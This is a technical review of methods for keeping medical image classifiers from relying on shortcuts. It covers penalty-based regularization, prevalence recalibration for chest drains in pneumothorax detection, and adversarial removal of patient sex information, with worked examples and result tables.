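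Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) argue in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* that a penalty on everything outside the list does not distinguish an unlisted sign like this one from a shortcut, so it shrinks the model's reliance on both. If the two are correlated, the penalty can even move weight from the sign to the shortcut.

### Listed signs, unlisted signs and shortcuts

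Hong and colleagues divide the inputs of a model into three kinds:

- C, the known concepts, are the features on the experts' list, such as overinflated lungs.
- U, the unknown concepts, also affect the outcome but are missing from the list, as the saber-sheath trachea might be.
- S, the shortcuts, predict the outcome only in the training data. An example would be traces of a portable scanner that the hospital uses for patients who are too ill to stand.

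Their theory concerns linear models, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs:

Y = β<sub>c</sub>C + β<sub>u</sub>U + β<sub>s</sub>S + noise

The true value of β<sub>s</sub> is zero, because the shortcut has no effect on the outcome. The hard case is when S is a linear combination of C and U in the training data, S = δ<sub>c</sub>C + δ<sub>u</sub>U. A model can then put any weight t on S, subtract tδ<sub>c</sub> from the weight on C and tδ<sub>u</sub> from the weight on U, and make the same predictions. All of these models fit the training data equally well, so the penalty determines which one training produces.

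### What each penalty favours

L1 and L2 are standard penalties on the size of a model's weights. Hong and colleagues apply them only to features that experts have not listed, so they do not penalise weight on C.

**L1**, also called the lasso, penalises the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty is λ(|β<sub>u</sub>| + |β<sub>s</sub>|), where λ is its strength. It sets some weights to exactly zero. Among inputs that carry the same information, it keeps those that can produce the same predictions with the smallest total absolute weight.

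The **L2**, or ridge, penalty uses the squared weights: λ(β<sub>u</sub>² + β<sub>s</sub>²). Before multiplying by λ, the penalty is 1 for one weight of 1 but 0.5 for two weights of 0.5. L2 therefore spreads weight over correlated inputs and seldom removes any of them completely.

**EYE**, short for "expert yielded estimates", comes from Wang, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Credible Models*. They wanted models of patient risk to rely on accepted risk factors whenever the data allowed it. Let a be the sum of the absolute weights outside the list, and b the square root of the sum of squared weights on it. The penalty is then

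a + √(a² + b²)

Suppose that two inputs are perfectly correlated, that only one is on the experts' list, and that their weights must add up to 1. The EYE penalty is 1 if all the weight is on the listed input, 1.21 if the weight is split equally, and 2 if it is all on the other input. EYE therefore favours the listed input. In two tasks of predicting patient risk, the top features of models trained with EYE matched known risk factors better than those of models trained with the next-best penalty. The score for this match was about ten times as high in one task and twice as high in the other.

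*Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) first estimates how much changing an attribute of the input would change the label. The linear form of the method then multiplies the penalty on each weight by 1/|effect|, so an attribute with an estimated effect of 0.5 gets a multiplier of 2, and one with an effect of 0.01 gets a multiplier of 100.

Swapping U and S does not change the L1, L2 or EYE penalty. EYE depends on the unlisted weights only through a, the sum of their absolute values, so it selects between an unlisted sign and a shortcut by the same rule as L1. Wang, Oh and colleagues note that EYE reverts to the lasso when all the correlated features are outside the list. Only the causal-effect penalty treats U and S differently, and only if someone has estimated their effects.

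### An L2 penalty that creates a shortcut

A small example shows how an L2 penalty can make a model start using a shortcut. Suppose the outcome Y equals a single unlisted sign U, and the shortcut S has a correlation of 0.8 with U. Both U and S are standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. Regression without a penalty correctly gives U a weight of 1 and S a weight of 0, because S adds nothing once U is known.

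With an L2 penalty of 0.5 on both weights, training minimises

E(Y − β<sub>u</sub>U − β<sub>s</sub>S)² + 0.5(β<sub>u</sub>² + β<sub>s</sub>²)

where E stands for the average over patients. The minimum is where both derivatives are zero, which gives two equations:

1.5β<sub>u</sub> + 0.8β<sub>s</sub> = 1

0.8β<sub>u</sub> + 1.5β<sub>s</sub> = 0.8

The solution is β<sub>u</sub> = 0.86/1.61, or about 0.53, and β<sub>s</sub> = 0.40/1.61, or about 0.25. The penalty has almost halved the weight on the real sign and given the shortcut a weight it didn't have before. This happens because a large weight on U incurs a large penalty, and S resembles U closely enough that a small weight on S, which adds little penalty, can partly make up for the reduced weight on U.

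Suppose two patients both have a sign one standard deviation above average, so the right score for each is 1. The penalised model gives a score of 0.78 if the shortcut is also one standard deviation above average, and 0.29 if it is one standard deviation below. The penalised model's mean squared error is 0.09 on data like the training data and 0.28 when the shortcut no longer correlates with the sign. The model without a penalty makes no error in either setting.

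This result conflicts with Proposition 1 of Hong and colleagues, who claim that an L2 penalty never raises the weight on the shortcut. In their proof, they rotate the inputs into uncorrelated combinations and show that the penalty shrinks the weight on each combination, but this doesn't establish the claim for the weights on individual inputs. In the example, the combinations are the sum and the difference of U and S, and their weights are proportional to the first two rows of this table.

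| | No penalty | L2 penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| β<sub>u</sub> + β<sub>s</sub> | 1 | 0.78 |
| β<sub>u</sub> − β<sub>s</sub> | 1 | 0.29 |
| Weight on the sign, β<sub>u</sub> | 1 | 0.53 |
| Weight on the shortcut, β<sub>s</sub> | 0 | 0.25 |

Both combinations shrink, as proved. But β<sub>s</sub> is half the gap between them, and that gap grows because the difference shrinks more than the sum. The difference shrinks more because U and S are so alike that U − S varies little between patients, so shrinking its weight reduces accuracy only slightly.

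The proof does guarantee that the sum of the squared weights will not grow. In the example it falls from 1 to 0.35. But L2 may still do harm, because a model with smaller weights overall may rely more on the shortcut.

### When L1 drops the sign and keeps the shortcut

L1 does better in the same example. With a penalty of 0.5, it lowers the weight on U to 0.75 and leaves the weight on S at exactly zero. L1 fails when one shortcut can replace several signs.

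Suppose that the outcome is the sum of two uncorrelated, unlisted signs of the disease, Y = U<sub>1</sub> + U<sub>2</sub>, and that the shortcut follows this sum exactly in the training data. The standardised shortcut is then S = (U<sub>1</sub> + U<sub>2</sub>)/√2. A model that uses the signs needs a weight of 1 on each, for a total of 2, while a model that uses the shortcut needs a single weight of √2, or about 1.41. Both fit the training data perfectly, but L1 selects the second, which ignores both signs. L2 would put weights of 0.5 on each sign and 0.71 on the shortcut.

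With two equally important signs, L1 begins to put weight on the shortcut once its correlation with each sign exceeds 0.5, so the match doesn't have to be exact. In a hospital, cues that reflect how ill a patient looks are likely to meet this condition. For example, portable scanners are used for patients with many different signs of severe disease, so the traces they leave in the image can act as a proxy for all of those signs.

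The number of unlisted signs may also explain why Hong and colleagues' experiments do not match their theory. Their Proposition 2 gives conditions under which each penalty removes the shortcut, and they say standardising the data is enough to satisfy the condition for L1. L1 failed in their experiments even though the inputs were standardised, but those experiments had two unlisted signs and the proof covers only one.

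### Experiments with artificial data

Hong and colleagues generated data with two known concepts, two unknown concepts and one shortcut. They drew the concepts from a standard normal distribution and calculated the outcome as a weighted sum of all four concepts. In the training data they constructed the shortcut in one of three ways, and in the test data they replaced it with random numbers. They then trained linear models with a penalty strength of 0.001.

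To measure reliance on the shortcut, they fed 100 random values of S into each trained model and calculated the standard deviation of its outputs, which would be zero for a model that ignores S.

| How the shortcut arose in training | L1, L2 and EYE | Causal-effect penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated only with C | Removed the shortcut | Removed it, in fewer passes through the data |
| Correlated with U and part of C | Failed | Removed it |
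| The outcome plus random noise | Failed | Removed it |

In the first row, a penalty on everything unlisted works as intended. The known concepts (C) contain all the information in the shortcut (S), and weight on them is not penalised, so the model can drop S without losing information. The exemption for C matters. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues consider a model in which C and S are identical in training and an L2 penalty covers every input. The solution with the smallest weights then divides the weight equally between C and S.

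In the second row, L1 moved all the weight from the two unknown concepts to the shortcut, as in the calculation above, and L2 spread it across the concepts and the shortcut. Hong and colleagues report that L1, L2 and EYE all increased the models' dependence on S. This agrees with the worked example and contradicts Proposition 1, although they present it as consistent with the proposition.

They also varied the correlation between S and U from 0 to 0.5 and found that the penalties quickly became less effective as the correlation rose.

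The success in the first row did not carry over to neural networks. Hong and colleagues trained a network whose first layer had ten units and penalised the weights from the unlisted inputs to those units. The network still relied on the shortcut, even when the shortcut was correlated only with C. They suggest that depth weakens the penalty. This may be because a network can compensate for small weights in its first layer with larger ones in later layers, which the penalty doesn't cover. They recommend using simple models for this kind of mitigation, but that is hard to do with X-rays, where even finding the listed signs in the pixels takes a complex model.

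### Where causal effects would come from

The causal-effect penalty succeeded in all three rows, but Hong and colleagues had set the effects by hand. They gave the shortcut an effect of 0.001 and every other variable an effect of 1, so Kumar and colleagues' formula penalises the shortcut a thousand times as heavily as the other variables. The experiment shows that a penalty can remove a shortcut once somebody has identified it, but doesn't test whether anyone could have identified it from the data.

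Kumar and colleagues designed the method to find shortcuts automatically, and describe two situations in which the data are enough to determine the effects. In one, people assign the labels by looking only at the input, and the developer can produce copies of the input with one attribute changed. In the other, the data include every attribute that affects the label. This second condition fails if the records omit an important sign of the disease.

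The first condition could hold for X-rays that radiologists label from the image alone. But the method would then estimate an attribute's effect on the label, which may differ from the attribute's relation to the disease. If radiologists are more likely to report disease when an X-ray shows ECG leads, the leads affect the label, and the method will not penalise them.

However, the estimates don't have to be accurate. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear model, they only need to be in the right order. Suppose a sign has a true effect of 0.3 and a shortcut has none, but their estimated effects are 0.2 and 0.1. The multipliers are then 5 for the sign and 10 for the shortcut, so the shortcut is still penalised more. But a weak sign with a real effect of 0.02 gets a multiplier of 50, so it is penalised more than a shortcut whose effect the developer has overestimated at 0.1.

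Kumar and colleagues tested the method on text and on images of digits. The method requires a record of each attribute in the training data, and people don't record signs they haven't thought of. A clinician would therefore have to suspect that the saber-sheath trachea matters before the method could protect it.

### Tests on real data

Hong and colleagues also used three existing datasets. In each, they set up a shortcut that predicted the outcome in the training data but not in the test data.

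The first dataset contained coloured digits, and the task was to separate 0–4 from 5–9. The colour always matched the class in training and the opposite class in testing. The penalties worked here, probably because the colour was correlated with the known concepts. Raising their strength from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUROC by almost 0.9, so the model must have gone from relying almost entirely on colour to barely using it.

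The second dataset contained pairs of sentences, and the task was to decide whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. Negation words were the shortcut. Penalties stronger than 0.01 reduced reliance on these words but also made the predictions worse. Hong and colleagues attribute this to a partial correlation between the shortcut and the unknown concepts. This looks like over-suppression, but the unknown concepts were numbers from a general-purpose language network, so nobody can tell which meaningful features the model lost.

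Hong and colleagues used only one clinical dataset, MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records, to predict how long patients would stay in intensive care. They combined 19 real variables with ten artificial shortcuts generated from the length of stay itself. These shortcuts were difficult to remove with the penalties, as in the artificial data where S was the outcome plus noise.

This test is weak evidence about expert lists because no expert chose the known concepts. Hong and colleagues classed a variable as known if its correlation with the length of stay exceeded 0.1, which gave 12 known concepts and 7 unknown ones. The unknown concepts were therefore the weakest predictors, and a model could lose all of them without much effect on its error. A more realistic test would have left a strong predictor off the list.

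Wang, Jabbour and colleagues had obtained more encouraging results with EYE. They combined a network's predictions of listed concepts with the representation from a standard image network, and applied the penalty to the weights on both. In their first test, the task was to identify 200 bird species. The listed concepts were attributes such as beak colour, and the shortcut was the amount of noise in the photograph.

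| Model | Accuracy with the shortcut | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Listed concepts only | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Both, no EYE penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| Both, with EYE | 76.0% | 75.2% |

The model trained with EYE did better than one restricted to the listed concepts, so it had evidently kept some useful information from outside the list. But Wang, Jabbour and colleagues had linked the noise to the species through the listed attributes, which is the favourable case. They then replaced some of the listed attributes with random numbers, which made the task harder because the shortcut now carried information that the list did not. EYE still outperformed the standard network until they had replaced every attribute. An incomplete list therefore doesn't always lead to the failure that Hong and colleagues found.

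Their second test was diagnosing pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) on a set of 107,510 chest X-rays. Instead of a written list, they used the 2,048 numbers in the representation of a network trained to recognise an enlarged heart, since heart failure can lead to oedema. They removed patients until male sex and oedema correlated at 0.65 in training, and varied this correlation from −1 to 1 in testing. EYE did consistently better than the alternatives, but every method performed worse as the correlation reversed.

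One reason may be that the list contained the shortcut. Sex was almost uncorrelated with an enlarged heart in these data, but a network's representation can still contain some information about sex, and EYE would treat that information as listed knowledge.

The rule for setting the penalty strength is another weak point. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues chose the strongest penalty that did not make accuracy significantly worse than the standard network's on validation data, which had the same bias as the training data. The rule protects an unlisted sign if losing it would lower accuracy on those data. In the example with two signs and one shortcut, replacing both signs with the shortcut leaves accuracy on biased data unchanged, so the rule would allow a model that used only the shortcut.

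## Chest drains and the diagnosis of pneumothorax

When developers know which cue a model misuses, they can correct for it directly instead of penalising every feature that experts have not listed. The most studied example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let out the air in a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A model that relies on drains finds patients whom doctors have already treated and misses those whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed.

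### How a radiologist found the shortcut

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) discovered the problem when a radiologist reviewed a model's false alarms and missed cases and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then recorded which films in the test set showed a drain. The model was a DenseNet-121, a common type of image network, and the X-rays came from a public NIH collection of 112,120 films.

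The model's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly measured performance on patients who were already receiving treatment. The model's positive predictions were correct 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% in the group without. The three AUROCs can't all be based on the same comparison films, because the overall figure would then be 0.91, the weighted average of the other two. Part of the gap between cases with and without drains may therefore come from differences between the comparison films.

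Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the problem automatically. They clustered the network's representations of the pneumothorax films, then compared a cluster in which the model made many errors with one in which it made few. Drains were present in 17% of films in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster. A person still had to look at the films to see how the clusters differed.

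Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the test with a cleaner comparison, always using 300 films with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain as the negative cases. They trained networks on up to 24,000 films from CheXpert. The AUROC was 0.85 when all the pneumothoraces in the test had drains and 0.77 when none did. On NIH films, the same networks scored 0.81 and 0.66. Increasing the training set from 4,000 films to 24,000 improved the results for pneumothoraces with and without drains, but the gap on CheXpert shrank only from 10 points to 8.

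This test included no patients who had a drain without a pneumothorax, so it could not measure how often a drain causes a false alarm. *Automated Identification of Challenging Samples* (2024), a conference abstract, provides some evidence on this. It found that support devices, such as tubes, were more common in both a model's false alarms and its correct detections, and that missed pneumothoraces often had no such device.

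### The same score with two base rates

Kina and Petersen tested both kinds of error. In their training sets, 75% of patients with a drain had a pneumothorax, compared with 25% of patients without one. Each test set had 100 images, divided equally among the four combinations of disease and drain. They repeated the experiments ten times, using CheXpert and SIIM-ACR, a pneumothorax collection.

They describe the shortcut as a problem of calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A model is calibrated by group if this agreement holds separately for patients with and without a drain, so that in each group 80% of patients with a score of 0.8 are ill. Standard training encourages this, making the average score about 0.75 for patients with a drain and 0.25 for patients without one, matching the training prevalences. If the disease is equally common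 in both groups at another hospital, the scores will be too high for patients with drains and too low for the others.

Bayes' rule shows how to correct the scores. Let s be the model's score for a patient, and π<sub>v</sub> the training prevalence in that patient's group. If the scores are calibrated by group, then

s/(1 − s) = L · π<sub>v</sub>/(1 − π<sub>v</sub>)

The left side is the odds of disease. L is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common such an image is among ill patients in the group than among healthy ones. It represents the evidence in the image once the drain is known. To find the score s′ that the patient would have if the prevalence were π\*, keep L and replace the prevalence:

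s′/(1 − s′) = s/(1 − s) · (1 − π<sub>v</sub>)/π<sub>v</sub> · π\*/(1 − π\*)

With a target prevalence of 0.5 in both groups, the last factor is 1. Patients with a drain have a prevalence of 0.75, or odds of 3, so the formula divides their odds by 3. Patients without a drain have a prevalence of 0.25, or odds of 1/3, so the formula multiplies their odds by 3.

| Original score | Corrected score with a drain | Corrected score without a drain |
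|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

A score of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. If the patient has a drain, the corrected odds are 1 to 1, or a score of 0.5, because the drain alone suggested 0.75 and the rest of the image added nothing. If the patient has no drain, the corrected odds are 9 to 1, or a score of 0.9, because the rest of the image contained evidence strong enough to raise the score from 0.25 to 0.75.

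The correction can also change which of two patients ranks higher. Suppose a healthy patient with a drain scores 0.6 and an ill patient without one scores 0.4. The correction changes these scores to 0.33 and 0.67, respectively, so the ill patient now ranks higher.

The formula only works if the original scores are calibrated within each group. If a network is overconfident, the developer first has to recalibrate its scores using held-out cases where the diagnosis and whether a drain is present are both known.

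### Results on CheXpert and SIIM-ACR

Kina and Petersen tested this correction, which they call prevalence-equalized recalibration, and a penalty designed to achieve the same result during training. They compared both with four existing methods. CDAN trains the encoder against a second network trained to detect the shortcut, CMMD penalises differences between the two groups' representations, and Just Train Twice repeats misclassified cases. The fourth method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). After standard training on all the data, DFR keeps the encoder but trains a new classification head on a smaller dataset in which every combination of disease and cue is equally common.

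They also used two foundation models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, which are large encoders pretrained on many kinds of medical image. They froze the encoders and trained only a classification head. The table shows AUROCs on CheXpert, averaged over the ten runs. DCSM is one of two versions of the training penalty.

| Encoder | Method | Aligned cases | Misaligned cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Standard training | 0.995 | 0.226 |
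| DenseNet | Standard, then recalibration | about 0.73 | about 0.73 |
| DenseNet | CDAN | 0.691 | 0.675 |
| DenseNet | DFR | 0.806 | 0.452 |
| MedSigLIP (frozen) | Standard training | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| MedSigLIP (frozen) | Standard, then recalibration | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedSigLIP (frozen) | Training penalty (DCSM) | 0.681 | 0.857 |
| MedSigLIP (frozen) | DFR | 0.731 | 0.630 |
| MedImageInsight (frozen) | Standard training | 0.898 | 0.642 |
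| MedImageInsight (frozen) | Standard, then recalibration | 0.730 | 0.893 |
| MedImageInsight (frozen) | Training penalty (DCSM) | 0.773 | 0.890 |
| MedImageInsight (frozen) | DFR | 0.747 | 0.689 |

Kina and Petersen report that both of their methods did substantially better than all four existing ones, including CMMD and Just Train Twice. CDAN came fairly close on DenseNet, scoring about 0.05 below recalibration on both kinds of case.

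On SIIM-ACR, recalibration raised DenseNet's AUROC from 0.496 to 0.731 on misaligned cases but lowered it from 0.991 to 0.893 on aligned cases. The two versions of the penalty reached only 0.584 and 0.613 on misaligned cases.

With the frozen encoders, the recalibrated models did better on misaligned cases than on aligned ones, by 0.12 for MedSigLIP and 0.16 for MedImageInsight. The correction may have gone too far and now give patients without a drain scores that are too high. Or these patients' pneumothoraces may have been easier to see, since a working drain lets the lung re-expand.

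Recalibrating a model that already had the penalty generally made it slightly worse, and Kina and Petersen leave the reason for future work. With MedImageInsight, for example, the AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.683 on aligned cases and rose from 0.890 to 0.943 on misaligned cases. The second correction may repeat some of the first, but that can't be the whole explanation, because on SIIM-ACR recalibration made the results more even and slightly better overall for both versions of the penalty.

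### What the gain proves about the network

Kina and Petersen infer that the diagnostic features remain in the representation and that the classification head is the main bottleneck. The jump from 0.226 to 0.73 is weaker evidence that the features remain than it appears to be.

Recalibration multiplies the odds of every patient in a group by the same number, so it never changes the ranking among patients with a drain or among patients without one. Aligned and misaligned AUROCs exclude these within-group comparisons, because each compares ill patients from one group with healthy patients from the other. The gain therefore comes entirely from shifting one group's scores relative to the other's, and the model is no better than before at distinguishing ill from healthy patients among those without drains.

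The effect on a balanced test set is small. If the four combinations are equally common, aligned and misaligned pairs each make up a quarter of the comparisons between an ill patient and a healthy one. The other half are within a group, where nothing changes. A fall of about 0.27 on aligned pairs and a rise of about 0.50 on misaligned pairs therefore raise the overall AUROC by only 0.06.

The results do contain evidence that some signal survived. If a model's scores carried no information about the disease beyond whether the patient had a drain, the aligned AUROC would be the chance that a random patient with a drain scores higher than a random patient without one, and the misaligned AUROC would be the chance of the reverse. The two would add up to 1, before and after any recalibration by group. For DenseNet they add up to 1.22 after standard training and about 1.46 after recalibration, so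 its scores could distinguish ill patients from healthy ones within at least one of the groups, even before recalibration.

This signal might come from the lung, but it might also come from other equipment in the picture or from drains that the labels missed, since Kina and Petersen used an imperfect classifier to label most of their CheXpert films.

A simple calculation supports their explanation of why standard training scored so badly on misaligned cases. Suppose the evidence in the image separates ill from healthy patients with an AUROC of 0.77 in each group, and the logarithm of L follows bell curves of equal width. A perfectly calibrated model that used the training prevalences of 0.75 and 0.25 would then have an AUROC of about 0.99 on aligned cases and 0.23 on misaligned ones. These are close to the actual results of 0.995 and 0.226, although 0.77 was chosen to fit the second figure.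 A model can therefore have an AUROC far below 0.5 on misaligned cases even if it distinguishes ill from healthy lungs reasonably well and uses the base rates of its training data correctly.

None of this shows how much signal the network failed to learn. To find out, researchers would have to train the same network on an equal number of films in which drains and disease were unrelated, then compare the two networks on patients without drains. The frozen encoders provide only indirect evidence. Training on the biased data could not change them, so the shortcut must have entered through the head, and a head alone can therefore cause the problem. DenseNet's encoder, however, did train on the biased data. The recalibrated DenseNet also did worse than the recalibrated foundation models, either because their pretraining was better or because DenseNet had learned fewer signs of disease.

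DFR tests more directly whether the head is at fault, because it replaces the head. According to *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), DFR assumes that standard training learns the features well and independently of one another. If that were true here, a new head trained on balanced data should have been able to ignore the drain. On DenseNet, however, DFR reached only 0.452 on misaligned cases, and the results varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.122).

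A shortage of balanced data could explain this failure, since a new head for a DenseNet-121 has about a thousand weights to fit, while recalibration has only a few. But the representation may also lack some signs of disease, and recalibration can't recover anything lost before the final score. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that networks sometimes discard key attributes towards the last layer. They retrained classifiers on features selected from all the layers and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

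### The conflict with calibration by group

Equalizing prevalence makes scores miscalibrated within each group wherever the real prevalences differ. In a hospital with the same base rates as the training data, 75% of the patients with a drain and a corrected score of 0.5 would have a pneumothorax, so a doctor who read the score as a probability would badly underestimate their risk.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a similar conflict affects methods that change the representation. Some of these methods are designed to give the representations of ill patients the same distribution in both groups, and to do the same for healthy patients. If group and diagnosis are correlated, a model that achieves this generally can't also be calibrated within each group.

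Parikh and colleagues also point out that when disease severity differs between groups, the encoder can only match the distributions by giving the same representation to patients with different severity. For example, if patients with drains mostly had small pneumothoraces and patients without drains mostly had large ones, the encoder would have to treat a small one in the first group like a large one in the second. This is over-suppression, because the size of a pneumothorax affects treatment. Recalibration does not change the representation, and it keeps whatever ordering by severity the original scores had within each group.

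Another approach adjusts the scores to the prevalences at each hospital instead of setting them equal. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024) do this with Generalized Prevalence Adjustment, a method they present in *Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration*. They argue that features whose correlation with the label varies between sites may still contain useful information.

The formula above can make the same kind of adjustment if π\* is set to the local prevalence in each group. Suppose 5% of an emergency department's patients without a drain have a pneumothorax. A score of 0.75 for one of these patients would become 0.32, compared with 0.90 under the equal-prevalence correction. The lower figure is the better estimate of the patient's risk, provided that ill and healthy patients there produce the same kinds of images as in the training data. To use this version, the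 hospital needs to know or estimate the prevalence in each group.

### Using the correction in a hospital

The benefit of recalibration depends on which patients the hospital is comparing. If software sorts all of a hospital's X-rays by urgency, standard training may place an untreated pneumothorax below a healthy patient with a drain, and recalibration can fix this. If nobody in an emergency department has a drain yet, recalibration doesn't change the order, but it can change who triggers an alarm. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, a patient without a drain now triggers the alarm at an original score of 0.25, so the model catches more untreated pneumothoraces but also raises more false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 for these patients would do the same.

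The software also needs as input whether each new patient has a drain. A detector can supply this, and some are fairly accurate. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), researchers used an AI coding agent to build a detector that found every drain in its test set, with an overall accuracy of 97.1%, so its only errors were labelling films without a drain as having one.

False detections of a drain are the more dangerous errors for recalibration. A patient without a drain whose original score is 0.5 should get a corrected score of 0.75, but gets 0.25 if the detector wrongly reports a drain. The researchers set a low threshold to avoid missing drains, so someone using the detector for recalibration might prefer a higher one.

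Kina and Petersen's test sets are also small. Each has 100 images, with 25 in each of the four combinations, so each AUROC compares 25 ill patients with 25 healthy ones. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.73 from a sample of this size has a standard error of about 0.07, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.87. Averaging ten runs reduces the variation due to training, but it reduces the uncertainty due to the choice of test images only if the runs use different images.

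The fall in the aligned AUROC from 0.995 to 0.73 is a smaller concern, because the model no longer benefits from the drain but still distinguishes ill from healthy patients within each group as well as before. The fall would matter if the hospital wanted to find every pneumothorax, treated or not, because a drain would then be useful evidence.

To improve the ranking of patients without drains, a developer has to make the network better at recognising the collapsed lung. In *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022) gave networks information about where the disease was. Their "robust" AUROC, which is meant to exclude help from the shortcut, was 0.46 for networks trained only on whether each film showed a pneumothorax, 0.72 for those trained on boxes around the pneumothorax, and 0.82 for those trained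 on its exact outline. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) used a program that first locates the lungs and then examines the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax. It performed about equally well on films with and without chest tubes, and it found missed cases of pneumothorax in a large collection of X-rays.

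## Removing patient sex and age from what a model encodes

Sex and age affect the whole chest X-ray, through the shape of the torso, the amount of breast tissue and the size of the organs, whereas a chest drain takes up a small area that anyone who knows what to look for can point to. Networks detect these differences very well, so leaving sex and age out of a model's input data doesn't stop the model from encoding them. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, three radiologists judged the sex, age and race of patients from 480 chest X-rays, and the researchers found that a foundation model encoded this information "beyond human levels".

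Developers can instead train the encoder until its representation no longer predicts the patient's sex or age. This suppresses whatever predicts them, which is risky because a sign of disease can also carry information about sex or age, and age itself is often a risk factor.

### Training the encoder against a second head

Gradient reversal connects two heads to the same representation, one to predict the disease and one to predict sex.

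1. The encoder computes representations for a batch of X-rays, and both heads make predictions from them.
2. The training program measures each head's error and calculates the gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect that error.
3. Each head changes its own weights to lower its own error.
4. The encoder changes its weights to lower the disease head's error. For the sex head, the program flips the sign of the gradient where it enters the encoder and multiplies it by a strength λ, so the encoder changes in the direction that raises the sex head's error.

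The encoder therefore minimises

disease error − λ · sex error

while the sex head keeps minimising the sex error. It matters that the sex head goes on learning. Against a fixed head, the encoder could succeed by swapping its codes for men and women, which would hide nothing. A head that keeps learning would soon read the swapped codes correctly, so the encoder has to make the representations of men and women indistinguishable. CDAN, one of the methods that Kina and Petersen tried on chest drains, works on the same principle.

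An invented example shows how this can damage a real sign of disease. Heart size differs between men and women, and an enlarged heart is also a sign of disease. Suppose that raising one encoder weight makes the representation record heart size more strongly, which lowers the disease error by 3 units and the sex error by 5. With λ = 1, the quantity the encoder minimises changes by −3 + 5 = 2, so training lowers the weight and the network loses part of a clinically relevant feature. With λ = 0.5, the change is −3 + 2.5 = −0.5, so training raises the weight. Whether the network keeps a sign depends on λ and on how much the sign helps predict sex compared with disease.

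### Splitting the representation in two

Another approach gives the sex information a place of its own. The encoder's output has two parts, z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub>. One head predicts the disease from z<sub>1</sub>, the other predicts sex from z<sub>2</sub>, and both try to succeed. A penalty then discourages the two parts from carrying the same information. In the version that Müller and Berens tested, training minimises

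½(disease error + sex error) + λ · D(z<sub>1</sub>, z<sub>2</sub>)

where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. They compared three choices of D:

- Distance correlation looks at every pair of patients in a batch and compares how far apart they are in z<sub>1</sub> with how far apart they are in z<sub>2</sub>. It is high if patients who are far apart in one part are also far apart in the other, and zero only if the two parts are independent.
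- Mutual information is the amount that one part reveals about the other. An additional network estimates it by learning to tell real pairs of z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> from pairs that combine two different patients.
- Maximum mean discrepancy compares the overall distribution of values in z<sub>1</sub> with that in z<sub>2</sub>. It is zero if the two distributions are identical.

Maximum mean discrepancy is a doubtful choice for making z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> independent, because it measures how much their distributions differ. Minimising it can make the two parts alike instead. If z<sub>2</sub> were an exact copy of z<sub>1</sub>, the penalty would be about zero, even though each part could be predicted perfectly from the other.

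### Results for effusion and drusen

Müller and Berens tested these methods on frontal chest X-rays from CheXpert, with pleural effusion as the disease and patient sex as the shortcut. They selected the training images so that half showed an effusion and 95% showed either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. In a second task, the networks had to detect drusen, which are deposits beneath the retina, in cross-sectional retinal scans. The shortcut was an artificial filter that weakened a narrow band of fine detail, and it again matched the disease label in 95% of the training images.

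They also tested rebalancing, which repeats images of the rare combinations of disease and shortcut until all four combinations are equally common. At a correlation of 95%, each rare image has to appear about 19 times as often as a common one. In their inverted test sets, 95% of cases were misaligned. The table shows average AUROCs over five training runs.

| Method | Effusion, original test | Effusion, inverted test | Drusen, inverted test |
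|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Gradient reversal and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
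| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy and rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

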